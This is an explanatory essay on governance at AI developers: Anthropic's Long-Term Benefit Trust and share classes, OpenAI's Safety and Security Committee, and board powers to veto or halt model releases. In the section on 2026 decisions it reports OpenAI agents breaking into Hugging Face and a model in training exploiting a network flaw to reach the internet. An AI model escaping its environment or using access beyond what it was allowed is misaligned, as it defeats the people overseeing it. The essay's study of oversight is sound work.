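### Anthropic's Trust

Directors are unlikely to dismiss a chief executive who chose them, so a board's power to dismiss depends partly on who appoints it. In 2023, Anthropic gave much of the choice of its directors to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic, 2023) describes five trustees who elect and remove a share of the board that would grow to a majority within four years, in steps that depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic had raised. The trustees choose their own successors.

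The Trust chose Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025, which gave it two of the five directors at that point. It added Narasimhan in April 2026, and by the October prospectus its seats were a majority of the board.

Trustees cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit points out. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to dismiss him, or replace those directors with others who would. The prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

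In October 2026, Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, was the only one of the original five trustees still serving. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other three current trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, but none of the current four comes from that field. Thezvi calls the present Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That might matter if trustees had to judge whether a director was right to approve a particular model.

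### Five classes of shares

The Trust controls four of the seven board seats. Control of the other three, and the power to change the rules, depend on the rights attached to each class of Anthropic's stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | No end date |
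| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No end date |
| E | Employees other than the seven founders | Certain limited matters | No | With Class F |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes | Becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

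The table draws on Lichtenberg, Anthropic and thezvi. The general vote covers mergers, stockholder proposals and the three board seats that the Trust does not fill. The 50.1% and the Trust's majority are shares of different things, so they cannot be added together.

The members of Founder LLC are the seven co-founders. Each has one vote, however many shares they own, so any four can decide how to cast the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026) notes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the Class A holders.

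Class F is new, and The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The founders gained control of most other votes in the same year that the Trust completed its majority.

Founder control usually shrinks over time. Lehot (2026), in *Cloudflare Ruling Leaves Founder-Control Plans On Thin Ice*, compares it to an ice cube that is biggest on the day a company lists its shares. Founders usually own shares with ten votes each and lose votes as they sell. At Anthropic, by contrast, Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep their say in the LLC. The seven founders together own a little under a tenth of Anthropic. If each gave away 98% of their shares, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general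 vote.

This has a safety advantage, because founders can sell or donate stock to reduce their own financial pressure without handing control to outside investors. They could also keep control with almost no money at risk, which an ordinary investor would dislike.

Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of its directors, so it can skip some of the exchange's requirements. According to KSL, Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The Trust chooses four of the directors itself, so her place on the committee probably matters most for the other three seats, which the founders already control.

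### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic's trustees ordinarily answer to nobody. They own no shares, stockholders do not elect them, and they choose their own successors. Anthropic therefore included what it called failsafe provisions in 2023, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the Trust's design, explains that the required supermajority grows over time. The lawyers reasoned that Anthropic would need fewer corrections as it learned from experience, and that a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. They called the Trust a modest experiment.

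In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, pointed out that Anthropic had published neither the Trust's governing agreement nor the size of the supermajority. He argued that if stockholders could easily overrule or abolish the Trust, it could do only what they would tolerate. He wanted Anthropic to show that the Trust could do something stockholders disliked.

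He then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), published in his newsletter, ailabwatch, quotes two ways to change the Trust's powers in the later phase. One required 85% of all general votes, excluding the Trust's own shares and nonvoting stock. The other required separate approval from holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock (which early investors held) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock.

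Both requirements are hard to meet. Anyone with more than 15% of the votes could protect the Trust under the first route, and the founders could protect it under the second by refusing to agree. Neither route counts nonvoting stock, so large backers who held it could not vote to remove the Trust, though they could still lobby the people with votes.

The document was also hard to interpret. In a version of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman gave a reading, which he thought seemed crazy, in which Anthropic could not disempower the Trust at all while the Class T stock existed. Only the Trust could end that stock, by converting it. He also found a protection that gave the Trust five days to intervene before a transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes, and thought the threshold should probably have been 2%.

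The 2026 prospectus changed who can overrule the Trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can now do so together. Employees get their part of this power through Class E, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. An early employee who pledged a large holding would therefore have far more say than a recent recruit who pledged little.

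Requiring employees to agree makes the override harder to use than if the founders could act alone. How much harder depends on how often the two groups disagree. At OpenAI, over 90% of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board within days. If Anthropic's staff did the same, Class E would add a step but little protection. These voters do gain less personally from a higher share price, because they have pledged shares.

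### Is the Trust powerless?

The best argument for an override is that trustees can fail. They might become careless, fall under the influence of a government or a faction, or appoint friends who then appoint more friends. If nobody could correct the Trust, it would control most of Anthropic's board forever. Any company that gives permanent power to a small group that picks its own successors should probably have a way to take it back.

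Stein-Perlman's objection still holds despite this argument, because a failsafe that can override a bad Trust can also override a good one. The failsafe does the least damage if the people who can use it are not the people the Trust is supposed to restrain. An override that required approval from a court or a public official would meet that condition better than one controlled by the founders and staff.

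The prospectus settles part of the dispute by showing that the Trust now elects a majority of the board, which was only a promise when Stein-Perlman wrote. Public investors cannot undo that majority on their own, since Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. His fear that investors would override the Trust for profit is therefore much less justified than it was, and a conflict between the Trust and the founders is more worrying.

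Suppose the four Trust-elected directors decided that Dario Amodei was about to release something dangerous and voted to dismiss him. Their four votes out of seven would be enough. But if at least four founders and enough employees disagreed, they could use the override to weaken the Trust, and the directors it elected might soon lose their seats. If the founders were split, the dismissal would be much more likely to stand. The Trust therefore has considerable power, but it has the least in a dispute with a united leadership, which is when a critic would most want it to be strong.

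Timing would help the directors a little, because a board can dismiss someone in one meeting, while a vote of stockholders at a listed company normally takes weeks to arrange. That could be enough time to finish testing a model, but it would also be enough for staff to threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did over one weekend. Delaware law also requires the directors to approve most changes to a certificate of incorporation before stockholders vote on them, so a Trust-elected majority might be able to block any override that needed such a change.

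TIME reports that in November 2023 anxious investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not. His answer presumably reassured them, but it might not reassure someone who wants the board to be able to remove a reckless chief executive.

### When the founders leave

Class F lasts until at least five of the seven founders have left the LLC, and its votes do not shrink as founders leave. A decision takes four members when there are seven, but would take only two if there were three, so two people could end up controlling the general vote.

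When Class F ends, Class E ends too, and the joint override by founders and employees that thezvi describes should disappear. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, and the Trust would keep its majority of the board. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up each year. Companies used this arrangement in the past to slow hostile takeovers.

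The Trust would therefore be strongest after most of the founders had left. Thezvi expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic predicts that AI will transform the world. If so, the Trust will be weaker during the riskiest years than later.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone else obtains the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But they decide how much weight that purpose gets, so a hostile owner of the share could probably get most of what they wanted by choosing directors who shared their aims.

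### Founder control at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Parts of Anthropic's structure, which the company calls novel, have precedents. At the New York Times Company, a family trust holds most of the class of stock that elects about 70% of the directors, and public stockholders elect the rest. Meta's charter divides its board into three groups with staggered terms if the high-vote shares lose their majority.

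At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold shares with extra votes and can use them to fill every board seat. No separate body picks any of the directors. The figures below come from company and regulatory filings, and those for SpaceX predate its June 2026 listing.

| Company | Who has the votes | Share of the general vote | Seats they can fill | As of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Just over 50% | All | 2025 |
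| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | All | 2025 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | About 79% | All | Before June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, by majority | 50.1% | Three of seven | November 2026 |

Meta's directors can lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. The same is true of Musk at SpaceX. Other stockholders cannot outvote either man. If Zuckerberg opposed a proposal at Meta, it would fail even with 90% of the votes he does not control, because those would be only about 35% of the total.

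Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the company's votes, so dismissal is a more realistic threat to him than to Meta's chief executive. To dismiss him, the board would still need Page and Brin to accept the decision, or at least not to fight it. Neither has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, other stockholders could decide the matter.

Founder control is increasingly common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This may partly be because the most promising companies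 can insist on having several classes. These returns also don't measure harm to anyone other than investors.

Supporters of founder control argue that it protects a chief executive who wants to be careful. A founder with enough votes can hold back a profitable model without fearing a stockholder revolt, whereas the head of an ordinary company might lose their job for it. This is a real benefit if the founder is cautious, but the same votes prevent directors from stopping a reckless one. At Meta and SpaceX, whether founder control helps or harms therefore depends on one person's judgment.

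## Powers over deployment and other single decisions

Some boards can also stop a single decision, such as the release of a particular model, without removing the chief executive. Directors who want six more weeks of testing can then ask for them. How useful this power is depends on details that developers rarely publish in full.

### A ladder of powers

Directors may only have a right to be told about a decision, or they may be able to stop something that is already running. The table lists the main powers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

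| Power | What directors can do | What happens if they stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To be informed | Learn about the decision, before or after management makes it | It goes ahead |
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before management decides | It goes ahead |
| To approve | Accept or refuse what management submits | It waits |
| To veto | Block a decision, even one that management did not submit | It goes ahead |
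| To halt | Stop a training run, or withdraw a model already in use | It keeps running |

An approval right can be stronger than a veto when directors are busy, because management cannot proceed until the board approves. With a veto, any decision the board doesn't review goes ahead.

Suppose directors examine 60% of dangerous releases in time and recognize the danger in half of those. A veto would stop 30% of dangerous releases. An approval right would stop that 30% and hold up the 40% that directors had not examined, for a total of 70%. But it would also hold up 40% of safe releases, and management would press the board for quicker answers. If directors responded by rushing to examine everything and recognized only 40% of the dangers, the approval right would stop 40% of dangerous releases, not much better than the veto's 30%.

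For any of these powers, an outsider should ask:

- What does it cover? Public release is the obvious case, but a model can also do damage during training, or while only the company's own staff use it. Directors may also have a say over changes to the safety framework, the developer's published policy on testing for severe risks.
- Who starts the process? If management chooses what to submit, it can leave things out.
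- What happens if directors are silent?
- Who can overrule them?

Delaware law gives a company's board authority to direct it, so the directors of Anthropic or OpenAI could pass a resolution against a release even if no document gave them a veto. They would have to get the resolution onto the agenda, win a majority of a board that includes the chief executive, and rely on management to obey. A standing power to block releases lets a smaller group act and establishes in advance that management must stop the release.

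### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI replaced it with a committee of outside directors. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists the members as Zico Kolter (chair), a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In an update on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the new committee was able "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

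That power rested on OpenAI's own policy until October 2025, when two state attorneys general made it a condition of letting the company restructure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if the risk thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework would permit the release. Without that provision, management could answer any objection by showing that the model was below the threshold.

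The memorandum also commits the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions related to safety and security. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told Route Fifty (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025) that the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. The extent of that role depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI also has not explained which decisions it counts as safety and security decisions, so outsiders do not know what the committee has to approve.

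The public terms are clearest about releases. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, and "mitigation measures" could plausibly include limits on training or internal use. But neither attorney general's summary of the terms mentions stopping a training run.

**What directors may weigh.** When directors of OpenAI's for-profit company decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation is a stockholder, so on a literal reading the directors should also ignore the effect on its endowment.

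In the earlier delay model, this rule removes the company's value V from the calculation. If a delay costs humanity B in postponed benefits, and a disaster would do harm H, directors should delay when

p > B / H

If B is $20 billion and H is $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.2%, close to the 0.18% that was best for society in the earlier example. But the rule cannot stop directors from thinking about the share price. They could also argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, an argument based on the mission that also favors stockholders.

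Management cannot overrule the committee under these terms, but the Foundation's board might be able to. The board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution, which it could presumably amend. It would have to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change, though the memorandum does not require his consent. He could still argue in court that OpenAI had promised that the committee would keep its power to halt releases.

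The two boards still have mostly the same members. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, as saying that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". But she thought the settlement protected the mission better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

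The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a one-year deadline for OpenAI to have at least two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. Kolter was one from the start. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI still had no second and had since put two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, on both boards. Vélez and Vince each run a company that is an OpenAI customer.

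In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board. He has only a nonvoting observer's seat at the company. This appears to satisfy Delaware, but California's memorandum refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025.

Kolter, the committee's chair, may attend every meeting of the company's board and the board's committees, but he cannot vote. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about safety and security. These rights give him only information, but it could help the committee he chairs intervene in a decision that management had not submitted to it.

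### The advisory group that executives can overrule

OpenAI also has a Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own senior staff. The group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges how much risk remains, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. According to the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main safety framework, "OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject these recommendations", and the SSC oversees the result. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.

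The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. That would be a large change, because employees could then block the people who employ them. OpenAI could instead require the SSC's agreement before a release whenever leadership rejects the group's recommendation for stronger safeguards. The advisory group has the expertise but cannot stop a release. The SSC can, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Automatic referral to the SSC would focus the directors' limited time on the cases that worried OpenAI's own experts.

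The coalition also criticizes the Preparedness Framework itself. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025, so it did not mention the SSC's power to stop a deployment or the split between two boards. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. But OpenAI can be penalized under California law for breaking the newer framework, which the coalition says mostly applies to models that OpenAI deploys externally. OpenAI's promises about internal use are therefore probably the hardest to enforce.

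### Anthropic's division of authority

According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Anthropic gave the officer's job to co-founder Jared Kaplan in October 2024. If he still holds it, both decision-makers are founders with very large stakes in the company.

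The policy takes the final decision away from them only when Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because its systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' models unavoidably pose. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, the document in which Anthropic sets out its case.

This is a real approval right, and it covers an argument that a company in a race will find especially tempting. But the executives responsible for a report probably decide whether it relies "heavily" on that argument, and they could avoid a vote by putting more weight on a different one. Sharma, who helps write international AI standards, suggests that investors ask who makes sure the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds.

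The table compares this right with the SSC's power to halt releases.

| | OpenAI: SSC can halt a release | Anthropic: board and Trust approve certain Risk Reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Any model or AI system | Cases that rely heavily on the risk from other developers |
| Who starts the process | The SSC or management | Management |
| If directors are silent | Unclear while the contract is private | Anthropic lacks the approval it needs |
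| Who can overrule it | Perhaps the Foundation's board | Nobody directly, though the Trust could replace most of the directors |

Anthropic's board also has a say over the rules for deployment. When the company adopted the policy in 2023, changes needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. One change to a threshold can affect many later releases, so approving the rules may be these directors' most important role in deployment. Approving rules is also easier for part-time directors than judging each model.

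They can also use that authority to loosen the rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects to the third version of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause unilaterally. He also objects that Anthropic's separate legal compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use.

The board's safety and risk committee seems to have less power than the SSC. Sharma reports that the prospectus describes it as helping to oversee model safety and security. The prospectus also describes a release process in which a team of Anthropic's researchers studies whether each new model could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement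 that management defer to the board on such decisions. The committee's two members would probably need two more votes on the seven-member board to block a release.

The Trust has an advisory role in ordinary releases. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* describes it as advising leadership on major decisions about AI risks and effects on society.

Outside stockholders would find it hard to enforce the Trust's terms. Sharma reports that an investor or group can sue only if it has held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keeps it throughout the case. Amazon's and Google's nonvoting shares would not count toward the 10%. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can enforce the terms separately. At OpenAI, a public official with no stake in the company can go to court.

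### Google, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. The institute recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind mentioned internal bodies, such as an AGI Safety Council, that would review its plans for dangerous capabilities. Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decided whether to approve a release. Both companies have since published fuller frameworks. Internal reviewers may know far more than directors, but they normally work for the executives whose plans they review.

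xAI has the weakest arrangement of the three, on the institute's account. No procedure connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about deployment, so a model could fail a test without anyone having to hold it back.

A board veto would constrain Meta or xAI less than it would Anthropic, because Zuckerberg and Musk can replace directors who use it. It might still restrain them a little, because replacing directors over a safety objection would attract attention, and employees might ask what the objection was.

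According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind also support the option of a wider pause, on the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries stop together. They have not defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would make those judgments, so a director would have little basis for holding management to this promise.

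### Who decided in 2026

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened network access and began a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

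OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation of the breach. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in the decisions that led to the breach. Staff made one of those decisions, and so in practice held the power to halt something already running. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a test of the agents' hacking abilities. They advised that stopping the test "was not required".

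OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had envisaged an update before any model reached this level, and the coalition complained that the company was improvising its safeguards instead. The SSC could have insisted on new rules before the release. It is not publicly clear whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes or took no position.

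Another incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a flaw in network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

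A board cannot meet in 35 seconds, so engineers need authority to halt a training run in an emergency. Directors are better placed to decide when it may restart. If training stayed off until a committee agreed to resume it, a slow or inattentive committee would do no harm beyond delaying the work. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", but did not say who had to be confident.

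On 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". He attributes the delay to concerns researchers had raised and does not mention any board body. OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also presents the pause and the delay as company decisions.

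Anthropic also delayed a model, Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to thezvi, Dario Amodei counts the delay among the costly choices that show the company's good faith. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, he and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make such a decision.

These cases are good evidence that executives at both companies will sometimes accept a delay. Outsiders can learn little about the boards from them, because there is no public sign in any of the cases that directors wanted to stop and management wanted to continue.

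### Should a board have a veto?

Many directors could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one. They work part-time, few have trained a model, and Anthropic's August Risk Report is more than 80 pages long. A board with a veto would probably block some models for bad reasons.

A veto might still be worth having despite those mistakes. Suppose one release in a thousand would cause the disaster in the earlier example, destroying a $1 trillion company and doing $10 trillion of harm to others. Suppose also that directors with a veto would block 60% of dangerous releases and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. Over a thousand releases, they would wrongly delay about 100 models and stop an average of 0.6 disasters. The mistaken delays would cost $2 trillion, at $20 billion each, and stopping disasters would save an average of $6.6 trillion. If the harm to others were only $1 trillion, the saving would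 fall to $1.2 trillion and the veto would not be worth having. So the objection about expertise is much stronger for someone who thinks the worst outcomes are fairly mild.

A veto can also blur responsibility, because managers and directors can blame each other for a dangerous release. Suppose management misses 30% of dangerous releases and the board misses 60% of the ones that get past management. Together they miss 18%. If managers become less careful because they expect the board to catch their mistakes, and start missing 50%, the two together miss 30%, the same share management used to miss alone.

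Companies can reduce this problem by making executives sign their own case for release before directors see it. Sharma adds that if someone overrides a pause, the company should record who decided and why before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go ahead and explain later. He also wants clear consequences for managers who bypass a safeguard.

A veto's main advantage over dismissal is that it is much easier to use. In the earlier example, dismissing the chief executive made sense only if the chance of disaster was above 1.8%. Suppose a veto causes a delay that loses 2% of V and a quarrel that loses another 1%. The threshold is then 0.03V / (V + H), or about 0.27%, so directors could act on a danger nearly seven times less likely.

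Directors would also need less expertise than the critics suppose, because they only have to judge that the evidence of safety is too weak, not prove that a model is dangerous. They can hire outside experts or ask employees who disagree with management.

A company must also be able to afford the delay that a veto causes. Sharma suggests that before every launch, the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay, including continuing computing bills and the effect on executives' pay. Anthropic has enough cash to cover a delay of that length, though its directors would still have to explain the missed revenue.

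A narrow veto seems worth having, as long as management still has to make its own case for release. An approval right may be better for the few models that cross a serious risk threshold, because directors would have to review them.

### Why an unused veto is hard to interpret

Outsiders can't tell from the public record why a board has never used its veto. Management may fix problems first because it knows the directors would otherwise refuse. The directors may not be looking for problems, or may be unwilling to object. Or no model may have been dangerous enough yet to veto.

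Suppose an outsider thinks a board is equally likely to be vigilant or passive. Suppose also that a vigilant board has an 80% chance of going three years without a veto, because management rarely submits anything the board would refuse, and that a passive board has a 98% chance. Three years without a veto would then lower the probability that the board is vigilant only from 50% to 45%, while one known veto in that time would raise it from 50% to 91%.

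Critics of OpenAI have treated the lack of visible intervention by its nonprofit as a bad sign. In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Given the numbers above, this lack of evidence should have counted only slightly against the nonprofit's board.

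The trial of Musk's lawsuit produced better evidence. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or data before a "final review" had delayed a model many other times. This suggests that the committee routinely examines models before release, and it is much more than most boards can point to.

Two formal delays do not by themselves show how much authority the committee has. It has real authority if it held back a major model for a month when executives badly wanted to launch. An extra week to read test results would be weaker evidence, because the committee may have risked nothing by asking for it. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back, which could mean that executives respect the committee or that it has asked only for delays they did not mind. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty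 by publishing the date, length and reason for each delay.

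## What the board is told, and when

Directors can block a dangerous release only if they know about the danger. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) observe in *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's guide for directors, that boards depend almost entirely on management for the information they use to judge a company. So at an AI developer, the executives who want to release a model are often the people who describe its risks to the board.

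### From a test result to a board paper

Suppose an engineer finds that a new model can break out of its test environment and tells a team leader, who puts the finding in a safety report. An executive condenses the report into a page for the board, and directors discuss that page for ten minutes at their next meeting. The warning can fail to reach the directors even if nobody lies. If the engineer, the team leader and the executive each pass on 80% of serious warnings, directors hear about 51% of them.

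Directors would learn of more of the warnings, about 66%, if they also had an independent 30% chance of hearing each one directly from the staff who found it.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets much of its information from management. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it said company leadership would brief members on the safety evaluations for major releases (Peters, *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*). The committee can ask for more information, and its chair has testified that such requests have delayed models.

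The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Either way, somebody has to combine several specialists' findings before directors can see the overall risk. If Jain does this, it matters whether she can speak to the SSC without another executive present.

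Financial auditors already have this kind of access. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the audit committee of a US listed company hires the outside auditors, who report directly to it, so a chief executive cannot alone replace an auditor who raises problems. No similar rule covers the outsiders who test AI models.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze what the agents had done, and they published 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7–13 July, though OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July. If the SSC had hired the investigators, it could have chosen the dates.

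### Waiting for the next report

If problems arise at random times, the wait for the next board report is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full interval between reports, so it averages half that interval. That is about 45 days for quarterly reports and 15 days for monthly ones. If managers stop adding new information two weeks before each meeting so they can prepare the papers, the averages rise to 59 and 29 days.

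OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, 28 to 58 days after that. If the board received reports quarterly, the average wait for the next report would last most of the time between releases.

The table shows the chance that directors hear of a problem before the next release, if the problem arises on a random day between two releases 56 days apart. This ignores the time needed to prepare board papers. The last column gives P(stop), calculated from the formula using that chance, with authority at 0.9 and willingness at 0.5.

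| How directors hear | Chance they hear in time | P(stop) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly report | 31% | 0.14 |
| Monthly report | 73% | 0.33 |
| Weekly report | 94% | 0.42 |
| Notice within two days of the event | 96% | 0.43 |

Weekly reports do almost as well as urgent notices, but directors would have to read about fifty a year, most of them uneventful. An urgent notice is sent only if somebody recognizes the event as serious. If staff recognize only half of the serious events, the 96% falls to 48%, which is lower than the figure for a monthly report that lists everything unusual. A board probably needs both urgent notices and monthly reports, and the monthly reports should include incidents that staff considered harmless.

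### ChatGPT and OpenAI's former directors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner said in her May 2024 podcast interview that nobody had told the board in advance and that directors learned about it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman had given the board inaccurate information several times about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could hardly know how well those processes worked or what needed to change.

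*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes two occasions when OpenAI's directors were given inaccurate or incomplete information. In late 2022, Altman told them that a safety board OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned the test.

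Altman said he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also said they had found Altman forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact.

This reply explains why executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that they failed to mention it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that more than 100 million people signed up within two months. A rule requiring notice of each new model would not have covered ChatGPT, so a better rule would also cover any new product that makes an existing model much easier for the public to use.

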